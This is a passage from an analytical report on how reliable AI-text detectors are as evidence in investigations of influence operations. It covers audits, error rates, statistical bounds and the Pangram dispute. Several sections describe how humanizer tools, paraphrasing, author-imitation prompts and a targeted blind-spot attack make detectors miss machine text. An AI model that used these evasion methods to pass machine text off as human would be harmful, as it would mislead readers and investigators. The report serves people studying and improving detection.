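The benchmark is biased toward careless users of AI, the people who file invented citations, and this was hard to avoid. A lawyer who checks every reference and rewrites the draft may produce text that looks quite different, so the estimate probably misses many filings by careful lawyers. Stanford HAI describes it as conservative. The approach should still interest people who study influence operations, because operators sometimes leave a chatbot's refusal or error message in a post by mistake, much as lawyers leave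 invented citations in a filing.

### From court filings to influence operations

In all three disputes, someone had put their name to the text. A student handed in the essay, and lawyers signed the briefs and the appeal. If a detector showed that a machine had written the text, it was already clear who was responsible. In a case about a network of fake accounts, the parties would usually dispute who operated the network and who sponsored it, and even a perfect detector would not answer either question.

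AI use itself also mattered in the New York and Texas disputes, because a university code restricted it in one and a court rule required lawyers to disclose it in the other. But few laws forbid a person to write political posts with a chatbot. Evidence is relevant in a US court only if it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable, so a prosecutor or plaintiff would first have to explain why machine authorship matters. It might matter if a defendant swore that hundreds of volunteers had written the posts by hand. In a case about who secretly paid for a news site, the judge could reasonably doubt that a detector score adds anything to the bank records.

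The texts also differ. A brief has thousands of words of edited English, while a post may have thirty, perhaps translated from another language, so an error rate measured on briefs is not a useful guide to errors on posts. The finding that settings can move a result from 10% to 98% is still a relevant warning. An investigator who reports the share of posts flagged should also report the settings used, and preferably the share flagged under other reasonable settings.

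The biggest difference may be that disinformation investigations usually have no opponent. Newby's parents ran other detectors, Herrera described how he had worked, and the Colombian lawyers tested the court's own prose. Each had a reason to look for weaknesses and a place to present them. People behind anonymous accounts seldom appear to defend themselves, and a user whom an investigator has wrongly placed in a network may never learn of the accusation. Nobody will look for contrary results before publication unless the investigator does so or asks someone else to.

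## Error rates of current detectors in independent tests

Since 2025, independent researchers have measured the error rates of the main commercial detectors. The best ones now make very few errors on English text of a few hundred words. Error rates are higher or unmeasured for the short, translated and formulaic writing that disinformation investigations usually deal with.

### The Chicago audit

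The most detailed test comes from Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), they collected 1,992 human passages in six genres, all from before 2020. For each passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a text on the same topic and of about the same length. The researchers ran all the texts through three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality.ai and GPTZero) and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI trained on the output of GPT-2, a much older model.

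In the main comparison, each detector used whatever threshold best separated human from machine text in each genre. These were the false positive rates:

| Genre | Human passages | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 53% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 69% |
| News articles | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 78% |
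| Blog posts | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 65% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 52% |
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 31% |

The commercial detectors also missed few machine texts. In their respective worst combinations of genre and model, Pangram missed 2%, Originality.ai 4.5% and GPTZero 7%. RoBERTa missed up to 51%. All three commercial detectors made more errors on reviews than on longer texts.

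These figures are a best case, because the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing which texts were human. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. An investigator who doesn't know which texts are human can't tune a detector this way. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and RoBERTa 95%. At that threshold, Pangram missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the machine texts, depending on the model that wrote them, and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 2.9%. Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4, compared with at most 4.5% in any genre with tuned thresholds.

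About 160 of the human passages had fewer than 50 words, closer to the length of a social media post. Originality.ai returned an error for some of these, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this test. Pangram flagged 1.9% of the short human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the restaurant reviews, but no blog or news passages. GPTZero's rates ranged from zero to 3.3%. Pangram missed 22% of the short news passages by Claude Opus 4, but the percentages imply that this group had only nine passages, of which Pangram missed two.

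None of the six genres is much like propaganda. Half the human passages are excerpts from novels published before 2000, and everything is in English. Posts in an influence operation may be translations, repeat slogans, copy official statements or consist mostly of hashtags. The audit's machine texts came from a simple request for a clear, human-like passage on a topic, whereas an operator may ask a model to imitate a particular kind of person. Every passage was written entirely by a human or entirely by a machine. Jabarian and Imas tried one way of disguising the machine text, which was to put it through a rewriting tool. The next section covers tests of that kind.

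### Comparing detectors at a fixed false positive rate

A detector can miss little machine text just because it flags a lot of text, so Jabarian and Imas also compare detectors under what they call a policy cap. The user first sets the highest tolerable false positive rate, for example 0.5%. For each detector, the user then finds the threshold that catches the most machine text while keeping false positives on a set of human texts at or below the cap. The detectors can then be ranked by the share of machine text they miss. A cap also makes products comparable even though a score of 0.9 means something different on each.

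| Detector | Machine text missed at a 0.5% cap | Machine text missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.4% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

The ranges cover the four models that wrote the machine texts. Only Pangram meets the 0.5% cap without losing much of its ability to catch machine text.

GPTZero missed 100% of machine text under the 0.5% cap on false positives because it could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold the researchers tried between 0.1 and 0.9. That rate is about 14 of the 1,992 human passages, and the cap allows nine. If the cap had allowed five more, GPTZero would have missed under 3% of machine text. This is a reason to look at several caps before rejecting a product.

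The method is useful to an investigator because the cap on the false positive rate is set before the threshold, which rules out picking a threshold to suit the result. But the detector has to meet that cap on human-written text similar to the disputed text.

### What zero errors can prove

Pangram's clean record at a threshold of 0.5 does not show that its false positive rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

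(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With no false flags in 1,992 human passages, the upper bound on the false positive rate is about 0.15%, or one in roughly 660. For the 100 restaurant reviews alone, it is 3%. Pangram detected at least 97% of the machine text at this threshold, so an expert could defend a likelihood ratio of about 650 for a text drawn from the audit's mix of genres. For a restaurant review, the expert could defend a ratio of only about 33, even if Pangram detected every machine-written review.

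The formula also gives the number of control texts an investigator needs. To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.5%, a detector has to classify about 600 human texts without an error. A small sample also can't support a very strict cap on the false positive rate. Jabarian and Imas include a cap of 0.01%, but a single error in a sample of 1,992 texts already gives a rate of 0.05%.

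### Essays from before ChatGPT

The admissions-essay study is a useful check on the audit because its human texts came from the people whose writing the researchers wanted to judge. Isley and colleagues had nearly 7,500 applications to one US master's programme, each with at least five essays of roughly 250 to 500 words. They counted any flag on text from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT as a false positive.

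| Label counted as AI | Essays flagged, 2020–2022 | Applicants with at least one flag, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, "AI" only | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram, "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |
| GPTZero, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero, "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts as AI use at least tripled the error rates of both products, even when GPTZero's confidence requirement stayed the same. Testers do not all score this label the same way. Epoch AI, a research group that has tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, counts a "mixed" verdict on a fully machine-written passage as a miss. Anyone quoting an error rate should check which labels it covers.

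Isley and colleagues chose their settings by the error rate per applicant and kept only the two that averaged below 1%. They could not measure misses, because nobody knows which of the later applicants used a model. The study was also not entirely independent of the industry, because GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its software.

Text preparation affected the detector's results. The essays came out of a document converter with headers, formatting marks and sometimes the essay question still attached. Removing these changed the label on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of which had been labeled AI. An investigator who scrapes articles along with their menus, captions and boilerplate could easily get false positives in the same way.

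### Testing an outlet's older text

An investigator can copy this design by running the detector on texts that an outlet or online community published before language models were widely used. The archive should match the disputed texts, and the cut-off date needs care. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 application deadline, and GPTZero's strict setting flagged 0.3% of that year's essays, compared with 0.1% in the two earlier years. A few applicants may have used ChatGPT before the deadline, or the difference may be chance. An archive that stops at the end of 2021 would avoid this ambiguity.

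In October 2026, a test of this kind was used in an argument over whether detectors are biased against African writers. Timi Olagunju had written in the *Pan African Review* that they are, because African schooling encourages careful, correct English. If so, detectors should also flag the magazine's older articles. Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux ran 150 of the magazine's pre-2024 articles through Pangram, which flagged none. The share of articles flagged rose in 2024 and much further in 2025 and 2026. By the 3/n rule, the false positive rate on the older articles is probably below 2%. House style therefore doesn't explain the large rise in flags well, but even a 2% rate would be too high to settle the origin of any one article.

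A test on archived articles is unreliable if the detector's maker trained it on the same archive, labelled "human". The detector might then classify the old articles correctly but still flag new human-written ones in the same style. Whitcomb raises this possibility, which also applies to the Chicago audit because it used public datasets. Text that was never online is a better control. Isley and colleagues found low error rates on admissions essays, which are private, so their result is harder to explain by training data.

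Many sites in influence operations are too new to have an archive. The investigator then has to test writing from comparable sources, such as older outlets that cover the same subjects in the same language, and report the result as the error rate for that community of writers. The cost is low. At the prices Jabarian and Imas list, running 600 passages of under 50 words through Pangram would cost about a dollar, and running 600 news articles would cost about $14.

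### How errors add up across an account

Investigators usually accuse accounts, not single posts. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that an account with k human-written posts gets at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

where f is the false positive rate per post. At a rate of 0.5%, an account with 40 posts has about an 18% chance.

| False positive rate per post | 5 posts | 40 posts | 200 posts |
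|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 18% | 63% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 64% | 99% |

The bottom row uses Pangram's rate on restaurant reviews of under 50 words. At that rate, nearly every busy account run by a real person would have at least one post flagged as machine-written. In a community of 500 people with 40 posts each, even the 0.5% rate would produce about 91 falsely flagged accounts.

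Investigators can guard against false flags by requiring more than one. At a false-flag rate of 0.5% per post, the chance of two or more false flags in 40 posts is 1.7%, and of three or more about 0.1%. These figures assume that false flags are independent, but a person whose ordinary style resembles machine text may get several. Checking older posts from the same accounts would show whether this happens.

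### Where detectors do worse

*Spotlights and Blindspots* (2026) evaluated 15 detection models from six systems on seven English test sets and three collections of creative human writing, and no system excelled on all of them. The detector weaknesses most relevant to influence operations involve short posts, languages other than English, text by second-language writers and text from new models.

**Short posts.** In *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) took 3,000 real social media posts about nine disasters and made three more versions of each: the same post lightly proofread by a model, which they still counted as human; a machine-written post based on the same facts; and that machine-written post with an emotional phrase added. The generator was a small open model they had trained to write realistic disaster posts.

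OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, flagged 39.0% of the machine posts and 37.8% of the human ones at its default setting. The likelihood ratio of a flag was therefore about 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Binoculars, at its published threshold, flagged 1.8% of the machine posts and 1.4% of the human ones. Zhou and Zhan also tried Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT (a quicker relative of DetectGPT) and direct questions to a chatbot, using several families of language models. Across these 14 set-ups, a random machine post had a 40% to 52% chance of scoring higher than a random human one, compared with 50% for guessing. Retuning the thresholds on other disasters did not help, because the scores for human and machine posts overlapped almost completely.

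Retraining OSM-Det's final layer on posts from other disasters seemed to work much better, but much of what the detector learned was how the dataset had been put together. It caught 28% of the machine posts while flagging 1.7% of the human ones. A classifier that used only seven surface features, including hashtags, links, dashes and length, had a 78% chance of rating a factual machine post as more likely to be machine-written than an original human one. Removing such features lowered the retrained detector's score on this comparison from 73% to 59%.

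In 7% of Zhou and Zhan's test cases, the proofread human post and the machine post were identical, so no detector could have labelled both correctly. Zhou and Zhan did not test Pangram or any other commercial product, so their results don't contradict the low error rates on short passages in the Chicago audit. The audit's machine reviews also came from general-purpose models with a plain prompt, not from one trained to write this kind of post. Short length probably makes detection harder, and a specially trained generator may make it much harder still.

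In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) tested how scores for machine-written Russian text change with the instructions given to the model. Models from four families wrote texts on 45 tasks, each with several sets of instructions, including a neutral technical brief and a request to avoid typical features of machine text. Kirichenko scored the texts with an index of stylistic features, a trained classifier, a predictability measure and a language model acting as judge. Replacing the neutral brief with the request to avoid machine features made the texts look less machine-like by the first three methods and more machine-like to the judge. Two experts with different tools could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same change in instructions.

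Removing the emphasis marks from a text flipped a confident "machine" verdict to "human", because it changed which lines the software treated as headings, even though the wording stayed the same. Kirichenko built these scoring methods for the study, so commercial products may behave differently. But in a review of 73 papers, Kirichenko found no estimate of the false positive rate for Russian prose that covered both formal and translated writing. Russian state media and their translators produce a great deal of both. Translation can also make machine text harder to detect. On CoAT, an earlier Russian collection that Kirichenko cites, detection was 99% accurate for freely generated text but 62% for machine translations.

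The best-known criticism of detectors comes from a 2023 paper by Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. The detectors of that time wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays as machine-written when the essays came from TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. Many early tools treated predictable wording as a sign of machine writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary.

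Current commercial detectors seem to have improved a lot. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. But they had so few errors to compare that only a large gap would have shown up, and applicants to a competitive master's programme write better English than most people online. Kirichenko also lists studies in which scores still vary between groups of writers, including 2026 work by Stowe and colleagues.

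*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose chatbots as detectors, which is how many people use them when they paste in a text and ask who wrote it. Fifteen models judged 1,000 human texts and 15,000 texts written by the same models. The models released in 2026 missed 6% to 7% of the text from older models but 13.4% of the text from 2026 models. They wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human texts, compared with 36.5% for the models from 2024 and 2025. Asking a model about its own writing gave no consistent advantage.

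Dedicated detectors may keep up better with new models, since their makers retrain them. Pangram reports that its current version labelled 998 of 1,000 texts from Gemini 3.8 Flash as fully AI-generated. That is the company's own test, though, and the Chicago audit covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

### The dispute over Pangram

In 2026 people began using Pangram to make public accusations of AI use. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Pangram had been credited with helping to sink a lucrative book deal and with exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The argument over these accusations became heated in October, after the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing. Vauhini Vara wrote in *The Atlantic* that Pangram had flagged almost all of the winning story. Kundizeza calls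 the story "entirely my work", according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

Pangram's defenders have good evidence. Pangram was the most accurate detector in the Chicago audit, and its strict "AI" label flagged at most about 0.1% of the admissions essays from before ChatGPT. Whitcomb also cites the *Pan African Review* test. Pangram's *AI Detector* page advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy", and The Week reports that the company claims one wrong accusation in 24,000 cases. But in two of the three years of admissions essays, Pangram wrongly flagged at least one essay in 2,000, at least twelve times the claimed rate. Isley and colleagues used an older version, so the current one may do better.

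The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objects to the way people read such numbers, because accuracy depends on the mix of texts in a test. In a collection that is 99% human, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Bender also criticises Pangram for publishing some case studies that cover only misses or only false positives. She is especially suspicious of one reporting no false positives on 25,996 student essays, because a perfect result often means something went wrong, such as test essays ending up in the training data. She places the accusations in a longer history of Black authors having to meet impossible standards of proof.

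A detector with a true error rate of one in 24,000 would have about a one in three chance of making no errors in a sample of that size, so a perfect score is less suspicious than it looks. Bender's concern about training data is harder for people outside the company to resolve. Even if the result is sound, it puts the upper bound on the error rate at about one in 8,700, and only for American student essays.

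In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) describes a reader falsely accusing him of using AI in an old post. The reader pointed to a section of about 300 words, which Pangram labelled 100% AI with high confidence. When deBoer submitted the whole post of about 5,000 words, including that section, Pangram labelled it 100% human. It also labelled smaller pieces of the section as human. Since Pangram's percentage is meant to be the share of a text that a model wrote, the three results can't all be right.

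DeBoer reasonably takes this as a sign that the software is brittle, but a detector with a very low error rate would also produce cases like this one. If a columnist has published 500 essays of that length, they contain about 8,000 sections of 300 words, and a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about eight of them. A hostile reader who tries enough sections will find one. An investigator who searches a large archive for suspicious passages runs the same risk. The investigator can reduce it by deciding before the first test whether to submit whole articles or sections, and by reporting how many were tested.

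The strongest objection is to using Pangram as what deBoer calls a "one-shot gotcha machine". Given the audits, a Pangram flag on several hundred words of ordinary English is strong evidence that a model was involved, but other evidence is still needed, particularly when the writer or genre differs from those tested. The fiction in the Chicago audit came from English novels published before 2000, so its results are a poor guide to how the detector performs on contemporary short stories from Zimbabwe. Dated drafts and stories the same author wrote before 2022 would be much more informative than running the software again.

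## Paraphrasing and the loss of detection

Paraphrasing means rewording a machine-written text, by hand or with another model, while keeping its meaning. Most published error rates for detectors describe unaltered machine-written text. An operator who expects scrutiny may alter the text, and companies sell software called humanizers for this purpose. In tests since 2023, paraphrasing has made detectors miss anywhere from almost none to almost all of the text they had previously detected, depending on the detector, the rewriting tool and the date of the test.

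### The 2023 paraphrase experiment

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) built a paraphrasing model called DIPPER. They trained it on paragraphs from different English translations of the same foreign novels, which express the same meaning in different words. Three language models, the largest being GPT-3.5, wrote 300-token continuations of short Wikipedia extracts, and DIPPER paraphrased the continuations.

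For each detector, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human continuations. At that setting, DetectGPT caught 70.3% of the text from GPT-2 XL, the smallest of the three models, but 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing. Of these paraphrases, 94% scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to their originals than the average pair of human paraphrases did to each other.

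Paraphrasing reduced the likelihood ratio of a DetectGPT flag from about 70 to 4.6. It raised the ratio for an unflagged text from 0.30 to 0.96, so a "human" verdict on a paraphrased text was almost no evidence of its origin.

The detectors of 2023 were weak even before paraphrasing. DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of unaltered text from a mid-sized model, OPT-13B, and none from GPT-3.5. GPTZero caught 13.9% of the GPT-2 text before paraphrasing and 1.2% after. Detection of watermarked text, which the next section covers, held up best, at 57.2% after paraphrasing. The figures for commercial products are now out of date, but open detectors are still vulnerable. Tufts, Zhao and Li, in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven of them, including Binoculars, and found that moderate effort was enough to evade them.

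### Searching a provider's stored outputs

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares content rather than style. The company that runs a model stores everything the model generates. When someone submits a suspicious text, the company searches these outputs for the one closest in content and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps most of the content, so a reworded text should still match its original.

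They tested this search on two stores of 15 million outputs each, again with a false positive rate of 1%. It found 97.3% of paraphrased passages in the store based on books and 80.4% in the one based on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia figure had fallen by almost ten percentage points as the store grew from one million outputs to 15 million, and a popular chatbot produces far more than 15 million. The search found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only the first 20 words, and performance levelled off at around 50 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

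A match in a provider's stored outputs would be more informative than a detector score, because it would point to a particular provider, whose records could add an account and a date. But only the provider can run the search, and it decides who may submit queries. Keeping every user's output also creates a privacy risk. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leave no central store to search.

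Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, found two further weaknesses in detectors that search a store of a model's past outputs. After five rounds of paraphrasing, the search found fewer than 60% of the machine texts. It also flagged human writing as machine text. If someone asks the model to reword a student's essay, the store then contains a near copy, and the search will match the student's original to it. This happened every time in their experiments.

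The same thing can happen innocently when people ask a chatbot to tidy their own drafts. A match therefore shows that the model once produced something very similar, but not which version came first. A provider that records the dates of its outputs can often settle this, because a text published before the stored output can't have come from it.

### The Sadasivan bound

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that no detector can work well if machine writing becomes similar enough to human writing.

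The total variation distance (TV) measures how different two sources of text are. For machine and human text, it is the largest possible gap, across all sets of texts, between the probability that a machine text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. The texts a detector would flag form one such set, so at a TV of 0.2, the detector's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most 20 percentage points.

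AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Since the true positive rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and can't exceed 1, the curve has a ceiling. The area under that ceiling gives the bound:

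AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank a machine text above a human one at most 68% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, it could catch at most 21% of machine texts, so a flag would have a likelihood ratio of at most 21. To catch 90% at that false positive rate, TV has to be at least 0.89.

The bound is a theorem, but the pessimistic conclusion also assumes that better models reduce the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with small artificial languages, where they could calculate TV exactly, and with estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size. Nobody can measure TV directly for real prose because there are far too many possible texts.

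The bound also gives a more hopeful picture of recent models, because a detector's AUROC implies a minimum TV of 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). In the Chicago audit, Pangram's lowest AUROC for any genre and model was 0.998, on restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. That implies a TV of at least about 0.93 for those reviews, allowing for sampling error. Text that a 2025 model writes in response to a plain request is evidently still far from human writing. The bound matters more for text that someone has deliberately moved closer to human writing, by paraphrasing or by training a model on a particular group's writing.

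### Whether a campaign's many texts help

Chakraborty and colleagues replied within weeks, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that the bound applies to one text at a time. Their example is a Twitter account with many posts. If all n posts come from the same source, the relevant quantity is the distance between whole collections of posts, and it approaches 1 exponentially:

TVₙ ≈ 1 − exp(−n · I)

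Here I is a positive number, the Chernoff information, that measures how distinguishable the sources are on a single post. The number of posts needed for a given AUROC, written ε, grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − ε))

where δ is the TV for a single post. Halving δ quadruples the number of posts required, but some finite number is always enough unless the two sources are identical. In one experiment with a simple classifier, judging two passages together instead of one raised the AUROC from 73% to 97%. Paraphrasing lowered the performance of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector by about 15%, though it still improved as the passages got longer.

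As Schnell points out, the two papers don't contradict each other. Sadasivan and colleagues ask what happens as the sources become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues ask how well the sources can be told apart with more evidence, as long as some difference remains.

The formula assumes independent draws from one source, so the reply may not hold for an influence campaign, even one that produces thousands of posts. An operator may give a model the same instructions and talking points all week, or publish fifty rewordings of one message, and those posts would not be independent.

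The paper's second formula is for dependent texts, which it sorts into groups, such as all the posts on one talking point. It adds terms that grow with the size of the groups and with the strength of association, ρ, inside them. Suppose δ is 0.2, the target AUROC is 0.95, and a campaign has 100 posts in ten groups of ten with ρ = 0.5. The number of posts required is then nearly six times as high as for independent posts. Collecting more posts on the same ten talking points raises it further.

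The assumption of a single source is just as doubtful. The calculation compares two possibilities, that a machine wrote everything or that people did, but a network may include automated accounts, paid staff who write by hand and real users who joined in. An investigator who pools their posts assumes they all have the same kind of author, which is part of what the test is supposed to establish.

Both formulas describe the best possible detector, which uses the exact probability that each source produces each text. A real detector can make the same error on many texts from one source, so more texts help only to the extent that they add new subjects, settings or writers.

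### Tests of commercial detectors on humanized text

Jabarian and Imas put every machine passage in their Chicago audit through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, and tested the detectors again. Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages in any combination of genre and model, and none of the novels or résumés. Originality.ai missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

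For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) at the University of Notre Dame collected 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013–2015 and half from 2023–2025. Gemini 3 Flash produced three new versions of each: one reworked from the abstract alone, one reworked using the full article as well, and one written from scratch from the article. The researchers scored everything with Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, applied a humanizer called Undetectable AI, and scored everything again. On the second scoring, each detector missed at least 96% of the machine versions.

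Epoch AI tested another way to disguise machine text by asking three 2026 models to imitate the style of particular authors. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai caught nearly all the text these models wrote from a basic prompt, but missed 10%, 11% and 18% of the imitations, respectively.

| Test | Disguise | Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–2% | 0–5% |
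| | | Originality.ai | 0–4.5% | 2–21% |
| | | GPTZero | 0–7% | 26–77% |
| Karr and colleagues | Undetectable AI | Pangram | 14–19% | 97–99% |
| | | GPTZero | 38–44% | 96% |
| Epoch AI | Imitating an author | Pangram | 0% | 10% |
| | | GPTZero | 1% | 11% |
| | | Originality.ai | 0.3% | 18% |

The Notre Dame miss rates before humanizing are high because they include abstracts that the model had only reworked. Pangram missed under 3% of the abstracts that the model wrote from scratch.

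Peer-reviewed work presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026 also found large losses. According to the University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026), Patrick Traynor and colleagues had language models write counterparts to about 6,000 computer security papers from before ChatGPT, then ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. The detectors missed between 0.3% and 99.6% of the machine papers and flagged between 0.05% and 68.6% of the human ones. Two of the five did well until the researchers slightly changed their request to the model, then became dramatically less reliable.

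In 2026, a journalist at the news site Indicator attacked Pangram and got it to label 86% of 588 machine-written samples as human. The journalist had found a weakness in preliminary tests and built the samples around it, so the figure does not estimate how often Pangram misses disguised text in general. It does show that someone with access to a detector and a few days can find a blind spot. The journalist was still fairly impressed by how well Pangram resisted other attacks.

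### Why the results differ

In both the Chicago audit and Epoch AI's test, Pangram and GPTZero caught nearly all plain machine text but missed a larger share when it was disguised in any way. False positives on older human writing were rare, and neither detector flagged any of Epoch AI's 495 human passages or the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015. GPTZero did badly against both humanizers. It also scored only 52% on humanized text from the Chinese model DeepSeek in a small test in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025).

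The two studies disagree about Pangram, which missed at most 5% of humanized text in one and at least 96% in the other. Text length does not explain the difference, because the abstracts in the second study averaged about 230 words after humanizing, while Pangram caught at least 95% of the humanized Amazon reviews in the first, which were about 80 words long before humanizing.

The threshold is an unlikely explanation too. Jabarian and Imas do not state which one they used for the humanizer test. Their tuned thresholds for reviews were very low, which would have made humanized reviews easier to catch, but those for novels and résumés were at or near the maximum score of 1, and Pangram still missed none of those texts. In the Notre Dame study, Pangram's average score for the humanized versions of recent abstracts was only 0.03 to 0.04, so a moderately lower threshold would have caught few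 more of them.

The remaining possible explanations are the kind of text and the versions of the software. Machine-written scientific text seems hard to detect. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific imitations but only 1% of the fiction. Still, Pangram caught over 97% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, so the subject alone can't explain the collapse in detection.

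The tools had also changed. In tests Pangram published in August 2025, its detector identified 95.6% of text from StealthGPT and 90.3% from Undetectable AI. A year later, the Notre Dame researchers tested version 3.2 of Pangram on text from version 11 of Undetectable AI, and it detected between 1% and 4%. Unless the company's test was unrepresentative, Undetectable AI had probably become better at evading Pangram.

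Masrour, Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools in *DAMAGE* (2025) and found that many detectors failed on the tools' output. They recovered most of the lost detection by adding humanized text to their own detector's training data. GPTZero displays a paraphrased passage that it flags and Pangram labels human, although the Chicago audit ranked Pangram higher. A company can always find such an example, so a buyer would learn more from a test that neither company designed.

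A miss rate for disguised text goes out of date faster than a false positive rate for ordinary human writing, because developers keep changing humanizers to evade detection. An expert who relies on such a miss rate should give the date and version of both the detector and the humanizer.

Humanizers can also damage the text. One example in the Chicago audit is a machine-written news story about a failed bill in North Dakota. After StealthGPT reworked it, the story blamed "a recent court loss" that was not in the original. Such errors don't prove that anyone used a humanizer, but they give an investigator something to examine when a detector does not flag the text. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their scientific meaning.

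### What a missing flag is worth

Disguise changes machine-written text and leaves ordinary human writing alone, so a detector's false positive rate stays the same while its true positive rate falls. If T₀ is the true positive rate on plain machine text, T₁ the rate on disguised machine text, and q the share of machine text that operators disguise, the overall rate is

T = (1 − q) · T₀ + q · T₁

Take a detector with a false positive rate of 1% that catches 90% of plain machine text and 4% of disguised text:

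| Share of machine text disguised | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 69 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 47 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 13 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.97 |

If operators disguise half their text, a flag loses about half its strength, but its likelihood ratio of 47 is still substantial evidence. The absence of a flag becomes more than five times weaker as evidence, and its ratio of 0.54 hardly changes the odds. An investigator seldom knows q, the share of machine text that is disguised, and this uncertainty weakens a negative result far more than a positive one. A flag becomes weak evidence only when nearly all the machine text is disguised.

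Epoch AI's measurements show the same pattern. Pangram missed none of 297 plain machine passages, so by the 3/n rule its miss rate was probably below 1%, but it missed 10% of imitations. If the operator might have asked for an imitation, the absence of a flag was therefore at least ten times weaker as evidence of human authorship, while a flag was only about a tenth weaker as evidence of machine authorship.

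A report that a detector "found no AI" in a network's posts should not clear the network. If a detector flags thirty of fifty articles, an investigator should not conclude that people wrote the other twenty. How much the unflagged articles count against machine authorship depends on how careful the operator was, which the detector can't measure.

### Human text that a model polished or translated

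A low false positive rate protects people who write without a model much more than those who write something themselves and then ask a model to improve the wording. In the Notre Dame study, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–2015. After Gemini reworked them, given only the abstract, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. For reworked abstracts from 2023–2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. The researchers had asked Gemini for better and more human-sounding prose, which allows more rewriting than a grammar check, so lighter corrections might trigger fewer flags.

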